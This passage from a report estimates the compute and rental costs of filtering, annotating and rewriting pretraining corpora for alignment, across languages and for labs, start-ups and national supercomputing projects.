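Four finalist models then annotated the same 5,000 documents, each with a prompt tuned for it. Kimi K2.5 judged the results, since it was too expensive to use for writing 102 million reflections but not for grading a sample. It accepted 95.4% of the Qwen model's reflections and 90.6% of those by gpt-oss-120b. Acceptance rates were almost the same on harmless documents. On documents with a harm score of 4, the Qwen model stayed at about 91%, while gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron fell to around 85% and GLM-4.5-Air to 77%.

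The team paid about twice the lowest price for a teacher that scored higher on difficult text, though it is less certain that the teacher was really better. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 80% of the time, in a check of only 83 reflections. A five-point advantage is small compared with a disagreement rate of about 20%, although the same judge scored all the finalists. For an English corpus and a tight budget, gpt-oss-120b would have been a defensible choice.

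### Rewriting and writing from scratch

The clearest cost figures for rewriting come from projects that rewrite web pages to help a student model learn more facts, not to align it. Either way, a teacher model reads a page and writes a new one, so these figures are a fair guide to the cost of rewriting for alignment.

Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, built the FinePhrase dataset by using a language model to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and lists of questions and answers. The model, SmolLM2, has only 1.7 billion parameters and generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or 33 million tokens per GPU-hour. Some of this speed comes from speculative decoding, in which a procedure that takes little compute predicts the next several tokens and the model checks them all at once.

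Niklaus and colleagues compare this with REWIRE, an earlier project in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 400 billion tokens in about 352,000 GPU-hours, or 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour. REWIRE used about thirty times as many GPU-hours per token, with a teacher about forty times as large. It also prompts the teacher to reason and plan before rewriting, so the teacher has to generate more text. Cosmopedia, an older collection of synthetic textbooks and articles, took more than 10,000 GPU-hours for 25 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues gathered the figures for other people's projects from published reports, and they warn that hardware differences affect the comparison.

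Commercial developers work on a larger scale. The American company Arcee AI used about 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its open-weight model Trinity Large. Generating that much text would take about 240,000 GPU-hours at FinePhrase's rate and more than 7 million at REWIRE's.

Writing new documents can also take little compute. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens built from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Models of moderate size, one of them based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, were trained on examples from an unnamed frontier model, then wrote questions about each passage and reasoned answers. Niklaus and colleagues put the compute used at 4,000 GPU-hours, or 20 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that rate, generating the 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues used would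 take fewer than 300 GPU-hours. With a model as slow as the one REWIRE used, it would take about 5,000.

The SYNTH team also tried its method on telecommunications, a narrow field with little text. It generated 460 million synthetic tokens from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and encyclopedia articles. Further training on the synthetic tokens raised a small model's accuracy on telecommunications questions from 41.6% to 56.7%. At 20 million tokens per GPU-hour, generating them would take one GPU about a day.

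*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports the compute used in a full pretraining run limited to 2.2 billion tokens of English web text. Yu and Xiong trained a teacher model with 1 billion parameters to rewrite this text faithfully and, in later rounds, to focus on what the student model had not yet learned. Over three rounds, training the teacher took 29 GPU-hours and running it took 89. Pretraining the student, which had 1.1 billion parameters, took 496 GPU-hours.

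The teacher therefore used about a quarter as much GPU time as training the student, a far lower ratio than in the work of Minder and colleagues. This was partly because the teacher was small and partly because the student trained on the same text repeatedly. One round of rewriting took about 30 GPU-hours, more than the 19 needed for one training pass over 2.2 billion tokens. But the student trained on 56.8 billion tokens, going over the original and rewritten text many times, while the teacher wrote each version only once. A community with a small corpus would probably repeat its text in the same way, which would make the teacher's work a smaller share of the total GPU time.

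### Whether a small teacher is enough

If small models can rewrite training text as well as large ones, many more people can afford to do it. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by having five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each rewrite English web text as mathematics problems. They then trained identical models with 1.2 billion parameters on an even mix of rewritten and original text, and averaged each model's scores on twelve English benchmarks.

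The student scored 13.80 with the smallest teacher, 15.31 with the 1-billion-parameter teacher and 14.76 with the largest. With bigger students (up to 6.2 billion parameters), no teacher above 1 billion parameters improved the score by more than about 0.4 points. Retraining the same student with a different random seed could change the score by up to 0.49 points, so these gains may be due to chance.

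The choice of small model mattered more. Models trained on SmolLM2's output scored an average of 16.55 across four formats, while those trained on the output of five other models of about that size scored between 14.49 and 15.54. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that SmolLM2 did better because its own training included rewriting. Its output was also more varied. In a sample of 1,000 texts from Qwen 3, 115 began with the same introduction, while the most common opening in SmolLM2's sample appeared three times.

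The finding seems well supported for making English web text more informative. *It's All Training* cites another study, BeyondWeb, which found diminishing returns above about 3 billion parameters. There are several reasons to doubt it holds for alignment in a smaller language.

The benchmarks tested facts, reading, mathematics and common sense, but not values. A high average score can also hide careless rewriting. Only 68% of the mathematics problems SmolLM2 produced came with a complete solution, yet the models trained on its text scored best. An incomplete solution does little harm in a large corpus, but a rewritten page that gets the rules about land or marriage wrong could do more, especially if few other pages cover the subject.

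Yu and Xiong used a 1-billion-parameter teacher to turn documents into questions and answers. Before they trained it for the task, only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source, compared with 96.1% afterwards. The judge that produced these figures also supplied the reward in training, which may have inflated the second figure. In a separate check of whether names in the output matched the source, the share of texts that did well rose less, from 62% to 76%. A small teacher may well be usable, but somebody has to train it for the task, and that requires a judge that can read the language.

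The difficulty of the instructions matters too. Niklaus and colleagues found one exception to their rule, REWIRE's multi-step planning prompt. With that prompt, a teacher with 4 billion parameters led to a score of 14.58, and one with 1 billion led to 13.72. Applying a constitution to a web page and citing the right articles is probably closer to that task than to writing a table. When Minder and colleagues screened their candidates, they could have afforded a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters but rejected it because of quality problems, even in English.

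Maini and colleagues used a small Llama model to rewrite harmful pages, and the model trained on the results became harder to attack. Small models are evidently good enough at rewriting for some alignment work in English. No one has shown the same for a language that barely appears in the small model's training data, so FinePhrase's price is better treated as a lower limit than as a forecast.

The tests also relied on a good supply of original text. When students trained only on rewritten tutorials, without the original half, their score dropped from 14.30 to 12.32. A community cannot make up for a shortage of real text just by running a cheap teacher for longer.

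### What the accounts leave out

Most of these figures describe a final run, and the total compute used was much higher. The experiments that led to FinePhrase generated over a trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the finished dataset contains. Minder and colleagues first ran a pilot on 10 million documents, which took 2,631 GPU-hours, and then repeated it "multiple times" with other kinds of reflection. Five repetitions would have used as many GPU-hours as the main run. They also pretrained five versions of the larger model to compare them. By their figures, this took three full runs and two extra final stages, or about 22,700 GPU-hours. A developer who already trusted the method would need 6,300.

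Some of the work produced no results. Minder and colleagues planted 60,000 special documents in the corpus for data-poisoning experiments they never ran, and added facts about the assistant's identity to a tenth of the reflections for a test they abandoned. The *Deep Ignorance* team pretrained at least four versions of its model, and the contract for all its pretraining runs came to $476,000.

Later users can avoid many of these costs because the teams have released models, data and, in most cases, their code and prompts. But some of the work depends on the language, so a community would have to screen teachers again, compile a new word list, and find out whether any judge can tell a good reflection in its language from a bad one.

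The counts also cover only machines. The Qwen teacher would have looked about 40% more expensive without engineers who knew how to tune the serving software. Six of the researchers reviewed the sample reflections, with no outside annotators. *Deep Ignorance* relied on more than 90,000 scientific papers that another project had already sorted into dangerous and harmless biology. A community that wants to filter or annotate by its own standards will rarely find such a collection and may have to pay speakers to create one.

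Finally, several teams used closed models but did not report what they paid. Minder and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to audit the classifier and to help rewrite the judge's prompt about 50 times. Yu and Xiong used Google's Gemini to label 10,000 examples. The closed models probably cost little compared with the GPU-hours, but the work depended on access to them.

The table lists the computing that the teams counted. FinePhrase, SYNTH, Cosmopedia and REWIRE are general datasets that were not made for a particular student model, so there is no single training run to compare their computing with.

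| Method and project | Teacher | Amount of text | GPU-hours | Share of the student's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering: *Deep Ignorance* | Llama 70B to prepare the filter, small classifier to run it | 550 billion tokens screened | About 2,900, if the run used every chip throughout | 0.83% of operations; about 18% of GPU-hours |
| Scoring only: Minder and colleagues | Small ready-made classifier | 1.15 trillion tokens screened | 579 | About 4%, for the 500 billion tokens used |
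| Annotation: Minder and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51.4 million documents | 13,012 | About 207% |
| Rewriting a small corpus: Yu and Xiong | OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion source tokens, three rounds | 118 | About 24% |
| New documents: SYNTH | Gemma 3 12B and others | 80 billion tokens written | About 4,000 | No particular student |
| New documents: Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion tokens written | More than 10,000 | No particular student |
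| Rewriting: FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion tokens written | About 14,700 | No particular student |
| Rewriting: REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion tokens written | About 352,000 | No particular student |

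## What the bill would be for a small, a medium and a very large corpus

Rewriting all the text that a small language has online would cost about $450 to $14,000 in rented computing, depending on the teacher model. Rewriting the whole corpus of a large general model would cost between $1.4 million and $41 million. No published project reports these totals, so they are estimates calculated for this report from speeds and prices that others have measured.

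### The formula

Start with a corpus of N tokens. The developer changes a share s of them. For each token of that original text, the teacher writes r new ones, so it writes N × s × r tokens altogether. Dividing by v, the number of tokens one chip writes in an hour, gives the GPU-hours. Multiplying by p, the price of a GPU-hour, gives the bill:

cost = N × s × r ÷ v × p

If a developer rewrote all 5 billion tokens of a language's text (s = 1) at their original length (r = 1), the job would take about 151 GPU-hours with FinePhrase's small teacher, which generated 33.1 million tokens per GPU-hour. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $450. REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter teacher generated 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour, so the same job would take about 4,545 GPU-hours and cost about $13,600. For $3, the small teacher could rewrite about half a million posts as long as the one about the hens,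 and the large one could rewrite about 18,000.

Setting r to 1 suits a faithful rewrite, but other methods generate far more tokens per source token. *It's All Training* reports that SYNTH's almost 80 billion tokens came from only about 80 million tokens of source passages, so r was about 1,000. In the telecommunications version, r was about 5. When a developer adds new documents and leaves the existing corpus unchanged, the cost depends on the number of new tokens, not on N, s or r. At SYNTH's speed, generating the documents that Tice and colleagues added would cost about $800.

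The formula underestimates the compute needed for annotation. The reflections of Minder and colleagues were about a twentieth as long as the documents they commented on, so r was 0.05. With that value and FinePhrase's speed, the formula gives about 80 GPU-hours for a job that took 13,012, because it leaves out everything else the teacher read and wrote. It is safer to base the estimate on the amount of text annotated. The annotated documents came to about 55 billion tokens, or 4.2 million tokens of original text per GPU-hour. At that rate, annotating a page took about eight times as much GPU time as rewriting it with FinePhrase's teacher and about a quarter as much as rewriting it with REWIRE's.

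A developer can also send the text to a company that runs the model and charges by the token. Such companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so the formula needs two prices:

cost = N × s × (i × a + r × b)

Here a is the price per token the teacher reads, b is the price per token it writes, and i is the number of tokens it reads per token of original text. If the developer sends only the text, i is 1. If every 1,000-token document comes with 2,000 tokens of instructions, i is 3. A constitution with detailed guidance can easily be that long, and the developer pays for it again with every document unless the provider discounts repeated text.

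### What an hour of computing costs

The bills below assume that an H100, the chip behind most of the published accounts, rents for $3 an hour. Measures of that price differed in late 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $2.95 on 28 November. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74 in completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A university that rents a few chips from a website will probably pay close to the advertised price.

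Nobody can be sure the $3 price will last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips, yet EconoTimes recorded weekly price rises of 2.1% for the H100 and 14.7% for its successor, the H200. Long contracts lower the rate. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that in August a one-year contract for an H100 cost about 86% of the monthly rate and a three-year contract 68%. These discounts help a national computing centre more than a community that needs 151 GPU-hours once.

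Newer chips cost much more per hour. EconoTimes put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November, and a budget in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) implies about $14. But newer chips also generate text faster, so the useful comparison is the price per token. Ornn, a company that tracks the price of computing, calculated this for gpt-oss-120b, the cheapest teacher that Minder and colleagues considered. At 1 September rental prices, with the chips fully used, a million output tokens cost $0.15 on a B200, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.12 on an A100, the H100's predecessor. The measurements for the two older chips come from different software setups, so the exact ranking is doubtful. Still, a university with a room full of A100s has no obvious reason to replace them for this kind of work, because rewriting a corpus isn't urgent and can run overnight for weeks.

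### How much text each language has

*MrBERT* (2026), which presents a family of multilingual text-encoding models, lists how many of their 6.1 trillion training tokens are in each language. The next table applies the formula to some of these languages, again with one token written for each token read.

| Language | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Rewriting with the small teacher | Rewriting with the large teacher |
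|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,121 billion | 67.4% | $373,000 | $11.2 million |
| Spanish | 524 billion | 8.6% | $47,000 | $1.4 million |
| Greek | 53 billion | 0.9% | $4,800 | $146,000 |
| Dutch | 46 billion | 0.8% | $4,200 | $126,000 |
| Estonian | 7.8 billion | 0.13% | $710 | $21,000 |
| Latvian | 5.0 billion | 0.08% | $450 | $13,600 |
| Welsh | 0.95 billion | 0.015% | $86 | $2,600 |
| Irish | 0.64 billion | 0.010% | $58 | $1,700 |
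| Occitan | 0.19 billion | 0.003% | $17 | $520 |

These are counts of the tokens one team trained on, which may differ a good deal from how many exist. Greek has more tokens than Dutch, which has roughly twice as many speakers, and Hungarian has more tokens than Italian. The most likely explanation is that the team repeated text in some languages or left some out in others.

A language's token count depends on the collection. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes a web collection with two to three times as much non-English text as two earlier ones, FineWeb and HPLT 2.0. In its sample of European languages, the counts range from about a billion tokens to hundreds of billions. A newer crawl or a looser filter could therefore double or triple a language's count, and the bill would rise in proportion. For Irish, the bill with the small teacher would still be less than $200.

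The European languages in these lists also have comparatively large amounts of text. Shipibo-Konibo appears in none of the lists. If its speakers gathered 10 million tokens, which would be a considerable achievement, rewriting them all with the large teacher would cost under $30.

### Three worked bills

The three cases below cover a small language such as Latvian (5 billion tokens), a medium one such as Greek (50 billion), and a mixed corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size Meta used for Llama 3. The last column assumes a closed model that costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. These are round numbers for illustration. Closed models vary widely in price, and the bill is proportional to the price.

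| Corpus | Small, fast teacher | Large, slow teacher | Closed model, paid by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 151 GPU-hours, $450 | 4,545 GPU-hours, $13,600 | $60,000 |
| 50 billion tokens | 1,511 GPU-hours, $4,500 | 45,455 GPU-hours, $136,000 | $600,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 453,000 GPU-hours, $1.4 million | 13.6 million GPU-hours, $41 million | $180 million |

A machine with eight H100s would finish the smallest job in 19 hours with the fast teacher and in a little over three weeks with the slow one. The largest job would occupy 52 chips for a year with the fast teacher and about 1,560 with the slow one.

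The two speeds seem to mark the ends of the realistic range fairly well. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, the fastest combination of prompt and teacher took 8 GPU-days, and the slowest, a 27-billion-parameter teacher with REWIRE's planning prompt, took more than 15 GPU-months for a comparable amount of text. Replacing a teacher of about 1 billion parameters with one of 12 or 27 billion generally multiplied the GPU time by five to ten. If a small language needs a teacher of that size to get readable prose, its 5 billion tokens would cost roughly $2,300 to $4,500.

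REWIRE's speed may be too pessimistic an estimate for a large teacher that rewrites without planning first. At $3 an hour, its rate comes to $2.73 per million tokens. Ornn's benchmark figures for another 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the same chip are $0.26 per million with the chip fully busy and $0.68 under more ordinary conditions. REWIRE's planning step probably explains much of the gap, but benchmark systems are also carefully tuned. A developer who skipped the planning and had a good engineer could perhaps rewrite the 5 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter teacher for $1,300 to $3,400.

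The closed model costs over 130 times as much as the small teacher and more than four times as much as the large one. The community could also pay a company to run an open-weight model. Ornn found that the cheapest open-weight model to reach a given score on a general benchmark cost roughly a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed model. If the same ratio held for rewriting, 5 billion tokens would cost about $12,000, and the community would not need to run any chips itself. It should compare offers, because for several popular open models the most expensive host charged between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much for output as the cheapest.

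Annotating the same share of documents as Minder and colleagues did would instead take about 130 GPU-hours for the small corpus, 1,300 for the medium one and 390,000 for the very large one. At $3 an hour, that would cost $390, $3,900 and $1.2 million. These estimates assume that their GH200 chips are equivalent to H100s and that a larger corpus contains the same proportion of harmful pages.

### The rest of the corpus

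If a 15-trillion-token corpus contains 5 billion tokens of Latvian, Latvian makes up about 0.03% of it. Rewriting the rest with the same teacher would cost about 3,000 times as much as rewriting the Latvian. *MrBERT*'s mix is similarly skewed. Its fourteen smallest language entries, from Serbian down to Occitan, total about 60 billion tokens, or 1% of the mix. Rewriting all fourteen with the small teacher would cost about $5,400, while rewriting English alone would cost $373,000.

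The own-language slice is therefore rarely the expensive part, but the model learns most of what it knows from the other 99.97%.

A developer could score all 15 trillion tokens and rewrite only the harmful ones. Minder and colleagues' classifier handled about 2 billion tokens per GPU-hour, so scoring would take about 7,600 GPU-hours and cost $23,000. It marked 5.5% of their tokens as harmful. At that rate, the developer would have to rewrite 825 billion tokens, which would add $75,000 with the small teacher or $2.25 million with the large one. The total is roughly $98,000 or $2.3 million, compared with $1.4 million or $41 million for rewriting everything.

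The saving depends on that inaccurate classifier. Its false alarms add to the cost of rewriting, and the pages it misses are not rewritten. A better classifier would cost more per token, but scoring is such a small part of the bill that a developer could afford one several times slower.

A community that continues training an existing model works with a much smaller corpus. It might mix 5 billion tokens of its own text with 45 billion of English and other text, so that the model retains what it learned in earlier training. Rewriting all 50 billion tokens, the medium case in the table, would cost between $4,500 and $136,000.

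### Why the burden is heaviest for small models

Minder and colleagues used about twice as many GPU-hours for annotation as for training. Two formulas show how quickly this ratio falls as the student model grows.

Let D be the size of the corpus in billions of tokens and P the number of parameters of the student in billions. Annotating one document in ten took 13,012 GPU-hours for 500 billion tokens, or 26 per billion:

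annotation = 26 × D

Training cost depends on both tokens and parameters, because nearly every parameter takes part in the calculation for every token. The team trained 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in about 6,300 GPU-hours. Dividing by 3 and by 500 gives 4.2 GPU-hours per billion tokens and billion parameters:

training = 4.2 × P × D

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives almost exactly the same number if the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, so the 4.2 is not specific to this project.

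Dividing the first line by the second removes D:

annotation ÷ training = 26 ÷ (4.2 × P) ≈ 6.2 ÷ P

Annotation costs about twice as much as training for a student model with 3 billion parameters. The two costs are equal at 6.2 billion parameters, and annotation costs 0.77 times as much as training at 8 billion and about 0.09 times as much at 70 billion. For a corpus of 500 billion tokens, annotation costs $39,000 whatever the student's size, while training costs $19,000 for the 3-billion-parameter model and $441,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Annotation would therefore triple the compute bill of a university training the smaller model but add only about 9% to that of a laboratory training the larger one.

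The ratio of annotation cost to training cost is the same for a small corpus as for a large one, because both costs grow in proportion to the amount of text. Repeating the text lowers the ratio, since it only has to be annotated once. Training a 3-billion-parameter student model on the same annotated corpus four times makes training four times as expensive, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 0.5.

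For a mixture of experts, P should be the number of active parameters. The largest model in *It's All Training* has 13.2 billion parameters, of which 1.05 billion are active. Annotation would cost about six times as much as training if P is the active parameters, but only about half as much if P is the total. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower than six, since mixtures of experts tend to use chips less efficiently in training. Still, the cheaper a student is to train, the more the altered data costs relative to training.

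Rewriting a corpus with the small teacher takes about 30 GPU-hours per billion tokens, as much as one pass of training for a student with about 7 billion parameters. The large teacher needs about 909 GPU-hours, which is more than one pass of training takes for any student with fewer than about 216 billion active parameters. A community that continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of its language would pay about $500 for the training. Rewriting those tokens first would roughly double the bill with the small teacher and multiply it by 28 with the large one.

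### Languages that need more tokens

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Its makers build it by finding the pieces of text that occur most often in a sample, which is usually mostly English. Common English words become single tokens, while a word in a language that was rare in the sample may be split into four or five. Languages with long compound words or their own script tend to have their words split into the most tokens.

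Teachers read and write tokens, so the same sentence can cost more in one language than in another. Suppose two languages each have 3 billion words online. If the teacher's tokenizer needs 1.3 tokens per word for the first language and 2.6 for the second, the first corpus has 3.9 billion tokens and the second 7.8 billion. Every bill for the second is twice as high, whether the developer rents chips or pays by the token. (The two rates are invented, but the gap between them is an ordinary one.)

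This surcharge is easy to count twice or to miss. If N was counted with the teacher's own tokenizer, the bill already includes the surcharge. But the counts in *HPLT 3.0* use the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, and a Qwen or Llama teacher would split the same pages into tokens differently. A developer can check the difference in an afternoon by running the candidate teacher's tokenizer over a few thousand pages and comparing the counts.

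More tokens per word also reduce how much of a document the teacher can read. Minder and colleagues gave their teacher at most 1,920 tokens of each document. In a language that needs twice as many tokens per word, that limit covers half as much text, so the teacher may have to judge a story from an excerpt that ends before the main point.

The student can use a different tokenizer from the teacher's. Developers who pretrain from scratch can build one that suits their language, as the SYNTH team did when it trained its main tokenizer on a multilingual collection. This lowers the cost of training but not the cost of annotation. If the teacher's tokenizer produces twice as many tokens as the student's for the same text, the ratio of annotation cost to training cost for a 3-billion-parameter student rises from 2 to 4.

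### Sharing one corpus among several models

Once a developer has paid to alter a corpus, reusing it for another model adds only the cost of storing and copying the files. If n models use the corpus, each one's share of the bill is the total divided by n.

Language communities could most obviously share the cost of rewriting text that no single community regards as its own. If 36 communities split the cost of rewriting the same 15-trillion-token corpus, each would pay about $38,000 with the small teacher or $1.1 million with the large one, and would then rewrite its own text separately. Minder and colleagues have already released their 500-billion-token corpus, in which about a tenth of the documents carry a reflection. A community that accepts their constitution can train on it without paying for annotation.

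The number 36 comes from *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from one set of 155 million English documents. That is an average of about 130 billion tokens per language, over twenty times what *MrBERT* had for Latvian. The corpus's structure would also help with alignment, though that was not its purpose. In the part that all the languages share, each row holds the same document in every file, so a decision about an English document can be applied to its translations. Minder and colleagues' classifier could score all 155 million English documents in about 80 GPU-hours, for less than $250. The 36 communities could then use those scores to filter their files without needing a classifier that reads their languages.

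Rewriting and annotating are harder to share this way, because each changed passage needs a new translation. A group planning a new collection of this kind could save money by changing the English first and translating afterwards. The teacher would then cost the same for 36 languages as for one. However, the translators would have to convey the tone of a reflection or a warning in each language, which is harder than conveying the facts.

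Communities also have to agree on what they share. They would probably all accept a filter that removes instructions for making weapons, but they would not all accept the same constitution if it had articles on family, religion or land, and each community that wants its own version has to pay for its own run. One workable compromise would be to share the filtering and a short list of common principles for the English text, and for each community to pay separately for the text in its own language, where a different version costs little.

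### Which number matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how far the bill moves.

| Input | Low value | High value | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 5 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 3,000 times |
| Tokens written per original token | 1 (faithful rewrite) | 1,000 (SYNTH) | 1,000 times |
| Teacher's speed per GPU-hour | 33.1 million tokens | 1.1 million tokens | 30 times |
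| Share of the text changed | 5.5% | 100% | 18 times |
| Tokens per word | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2 times |
| Price of an H100 for an hour | $2.74 | $3.53 | 1.3 times |

The price of a chip affects the bill least. The inputs with the most effect are mostly the developer's decisions about how much of the corpus to include, how much new text to produce and what share of the pages to change. Speed is partly a choice too, but less so for a small language if only large teachers can write it. A sensible order is to settle the scope, test a few teachers for speed and quality, and then look for cheap chips. The budget should also include trial runs, since Minder and colleagues' experience suggests they can easily double the total.

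For the smallest languages, it hardly matters if the estimate of the teacher's speed is off by a factor of thirty. Rewriting all the Irish in *MrBERT*'s mix would cost $58 at the faster speed or $1,700 at the slower one, and both are small compared with one engineer's monthly salary.

People also have to read some of the results, and for a small corpus that can cost more than the computing. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one example of human preference data costs $1.30, based on what an earlier English-language project paid its crowdworkers. A model could produce and grade a similar example for one or two cents. Speakers of a small language may well ask for more than $1.30, and a page takes time to read properly.

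At that price, checking a sample of 1,000 rewritten pages would cost $1,300. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the teacher's error rate to within about three percentage points for any large corpus. The $1,300 would be a negligible part of the bill for the very large corpus, but for the small corpus of 5 billion tokens it is nearly three times the cost of rewriting with the small teacher. Correcting the mistakes would require people to read every page. At 1,000 tokens a page, the small corpus has 5 million pages, and reading them all would cost $6.5 million.

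## Which laboratories, states and communities can pay

Most organisations that can afford to train a language model can also afford to alter its training text. Switzerland's national model, Apertus, took over 6 million GPU-hours for the final run of its largest version. Annotating a corpus the size of Apertus's would take about 390,000 GPU-hours at the rate Minder and colleagues achieved. A volunteer network could raise the few hundred dollars it costs to rewrite a small language's web text with a fast teacher model. Yet almost none of the projects below seems to have changed its pretraining text to give a model particular values. They tend to run short of machine time, engineers or competent readers before money.

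### Frontier laboratories

Even the largest cost is small for the companies with the strongest models. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, puts the spending of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the tens of billions of dollars. Rewriting 15 trillion tokens with a slow 70-billion-parameter teacher model would cost about $41 million, or 0.4% of $10 billion. These companies also have their own teacher models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both already tested training on documents about good conduct during midtraining.

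A laboratory of this size could pay for every smaller language at once. But it has little commercial reason to ask Irish speakers, for example, what a model should value, and if it doesn't ask, they have no say.

OpenAI instead offers countries access to its models. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) counted 18 "OpenAI for Countries" projects by June 2026 in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford policy brief. Governments can adapt OpenAI's closed models to local languages and public services, but they cannot inspect or retrain them independently, so they cannot align them through pretraining data.

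A country that lacks capital may offer text instead. Iceland gave OpenAI domestic data in return for access, as part of a partnership to preserve Icelandic. Iceland has lost some bargaining power, but it can presumably still use the same text for its own model.

### Companies and start-ups

Votee AI, a Hong Kong start-up, trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000, its founder Pak-Sun Ting told Gordon. If all of that went on chips at $3 an hour, it would buy about 83,000 GPU-hours. Rewriting 5 billion tokens of Cantonese with the slow teacher would add about 5% to the budget. Cantonese has around 80 million speakers, so Votee can hope for customers. A company working on Occitan would pay much less for rewriting but would have almost no potential customers.

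Some governments subsidise computing power. India rents out more than 38,000 chips at 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. At that rate, the slow rewrite of a 5-billion-token corpus would cost about $3,200, compared with $13,600 at the market price. In April 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model. Sarvam's first large release, a month later, was trained further from a base model by the French company Mistral, but Sarvam has since trained its own from scratch.

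South Korea's government runs a contest for the best home-grown model and requires entries to be developed independently. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest technology companies, for using a vision component from Alibaba's Qwen. A rule about components does not restrict the source of the training text, so a developer could satisfy it by training from scratch on pages that Qwen had rewritten.

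Other wealthy buyers are less strict. In September 2026, Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese company MiniMax. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat built its Sahabat AI models on American open-weight models. These companies mostly advertise command of the language and local data storage, because their customers ask for them. A company can provide both without changing the values in the corpus.

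### States with public supercomputers

Apertus is the best-documented national model. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They trained versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). About 40% of the text is not in English. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed over 10 million GPU-hours to this and related models, which would cost over $30 million at the rental price used earlier.

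*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest model's final run took about three months and over 6 million GPU-hours. Each chip processed about 723 tokens per second, so 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the reported figure.

Annotation would have added about 6.5% to that run's GPU-hours, and rewriting the whole corpus with the small, fast teacher about 7.5%. Rewriting it with the slow teacher would have taken more than twice as many GPU-hours as the run itself. The Alps supercomputer has 10,752 of the GH200 chips that Minder and colleagues used, so the annotation could have been finished in a day and a half using all of them.

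The Apertus team filtered its data mostly for legal reasons. It removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even if a crawler had collected those pages years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers.

Its toxicity filter, the nearest it came to aligning the corpus, covered nine languages. For each one, the team trained a small classifier on examples of bias and violence, then dropped the 5% of documents with the highest scores. A fixed share is a blunt rule because it removes the same proportion of a language's documents whether or not its web pages are mostly civil. The team applied no toxicity or quality filter outside the 20 languages with the most text, because the amount of text falls off so quickly beyond them. The corpus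 therefore kept any toxic pages the crawler had found in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages.

The team worked on values in post-training, partly with a Swiss AI Charter for controversial topics. Even there, it relied on a classifier built on a foreign model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to label the full set of training dialogues. It had first tested several models against a sample that volunteers labelled by hand.

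The team could easily have added documents about well-behaved AI, because it had already mixed about 2.4 billion tokens of old books into the corpus to measure how much the model memorises. That is more than 40% of the amount Tice and colleagues added.

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. Some of their chips are older or slower than an H100, so the grant provides less computing than the same number of H100 hours.

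The OpenEuroLLM consortium trained its first model, *Prelude 9B*, from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 chips of the Italian machine Leonardo. The release lists 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the training mix. It is a base model that has not yet been aligned or safety-filtered, and a post-trained version is due to follow. Annotating the training corpus would take about 260,000 GPU-hours on GH200 chips. Even if the consortium's slower chips took three times as long, the work would use under 8% of the grant.

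The Latvian company Tilde won 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, in a European Commission contest. It used them to train TildeOpen from scratch and released the model in September 2025. TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Rewriting 5 billion tokens of Latvian with the slow teacher would use about 0.2% of those GPU-hours.

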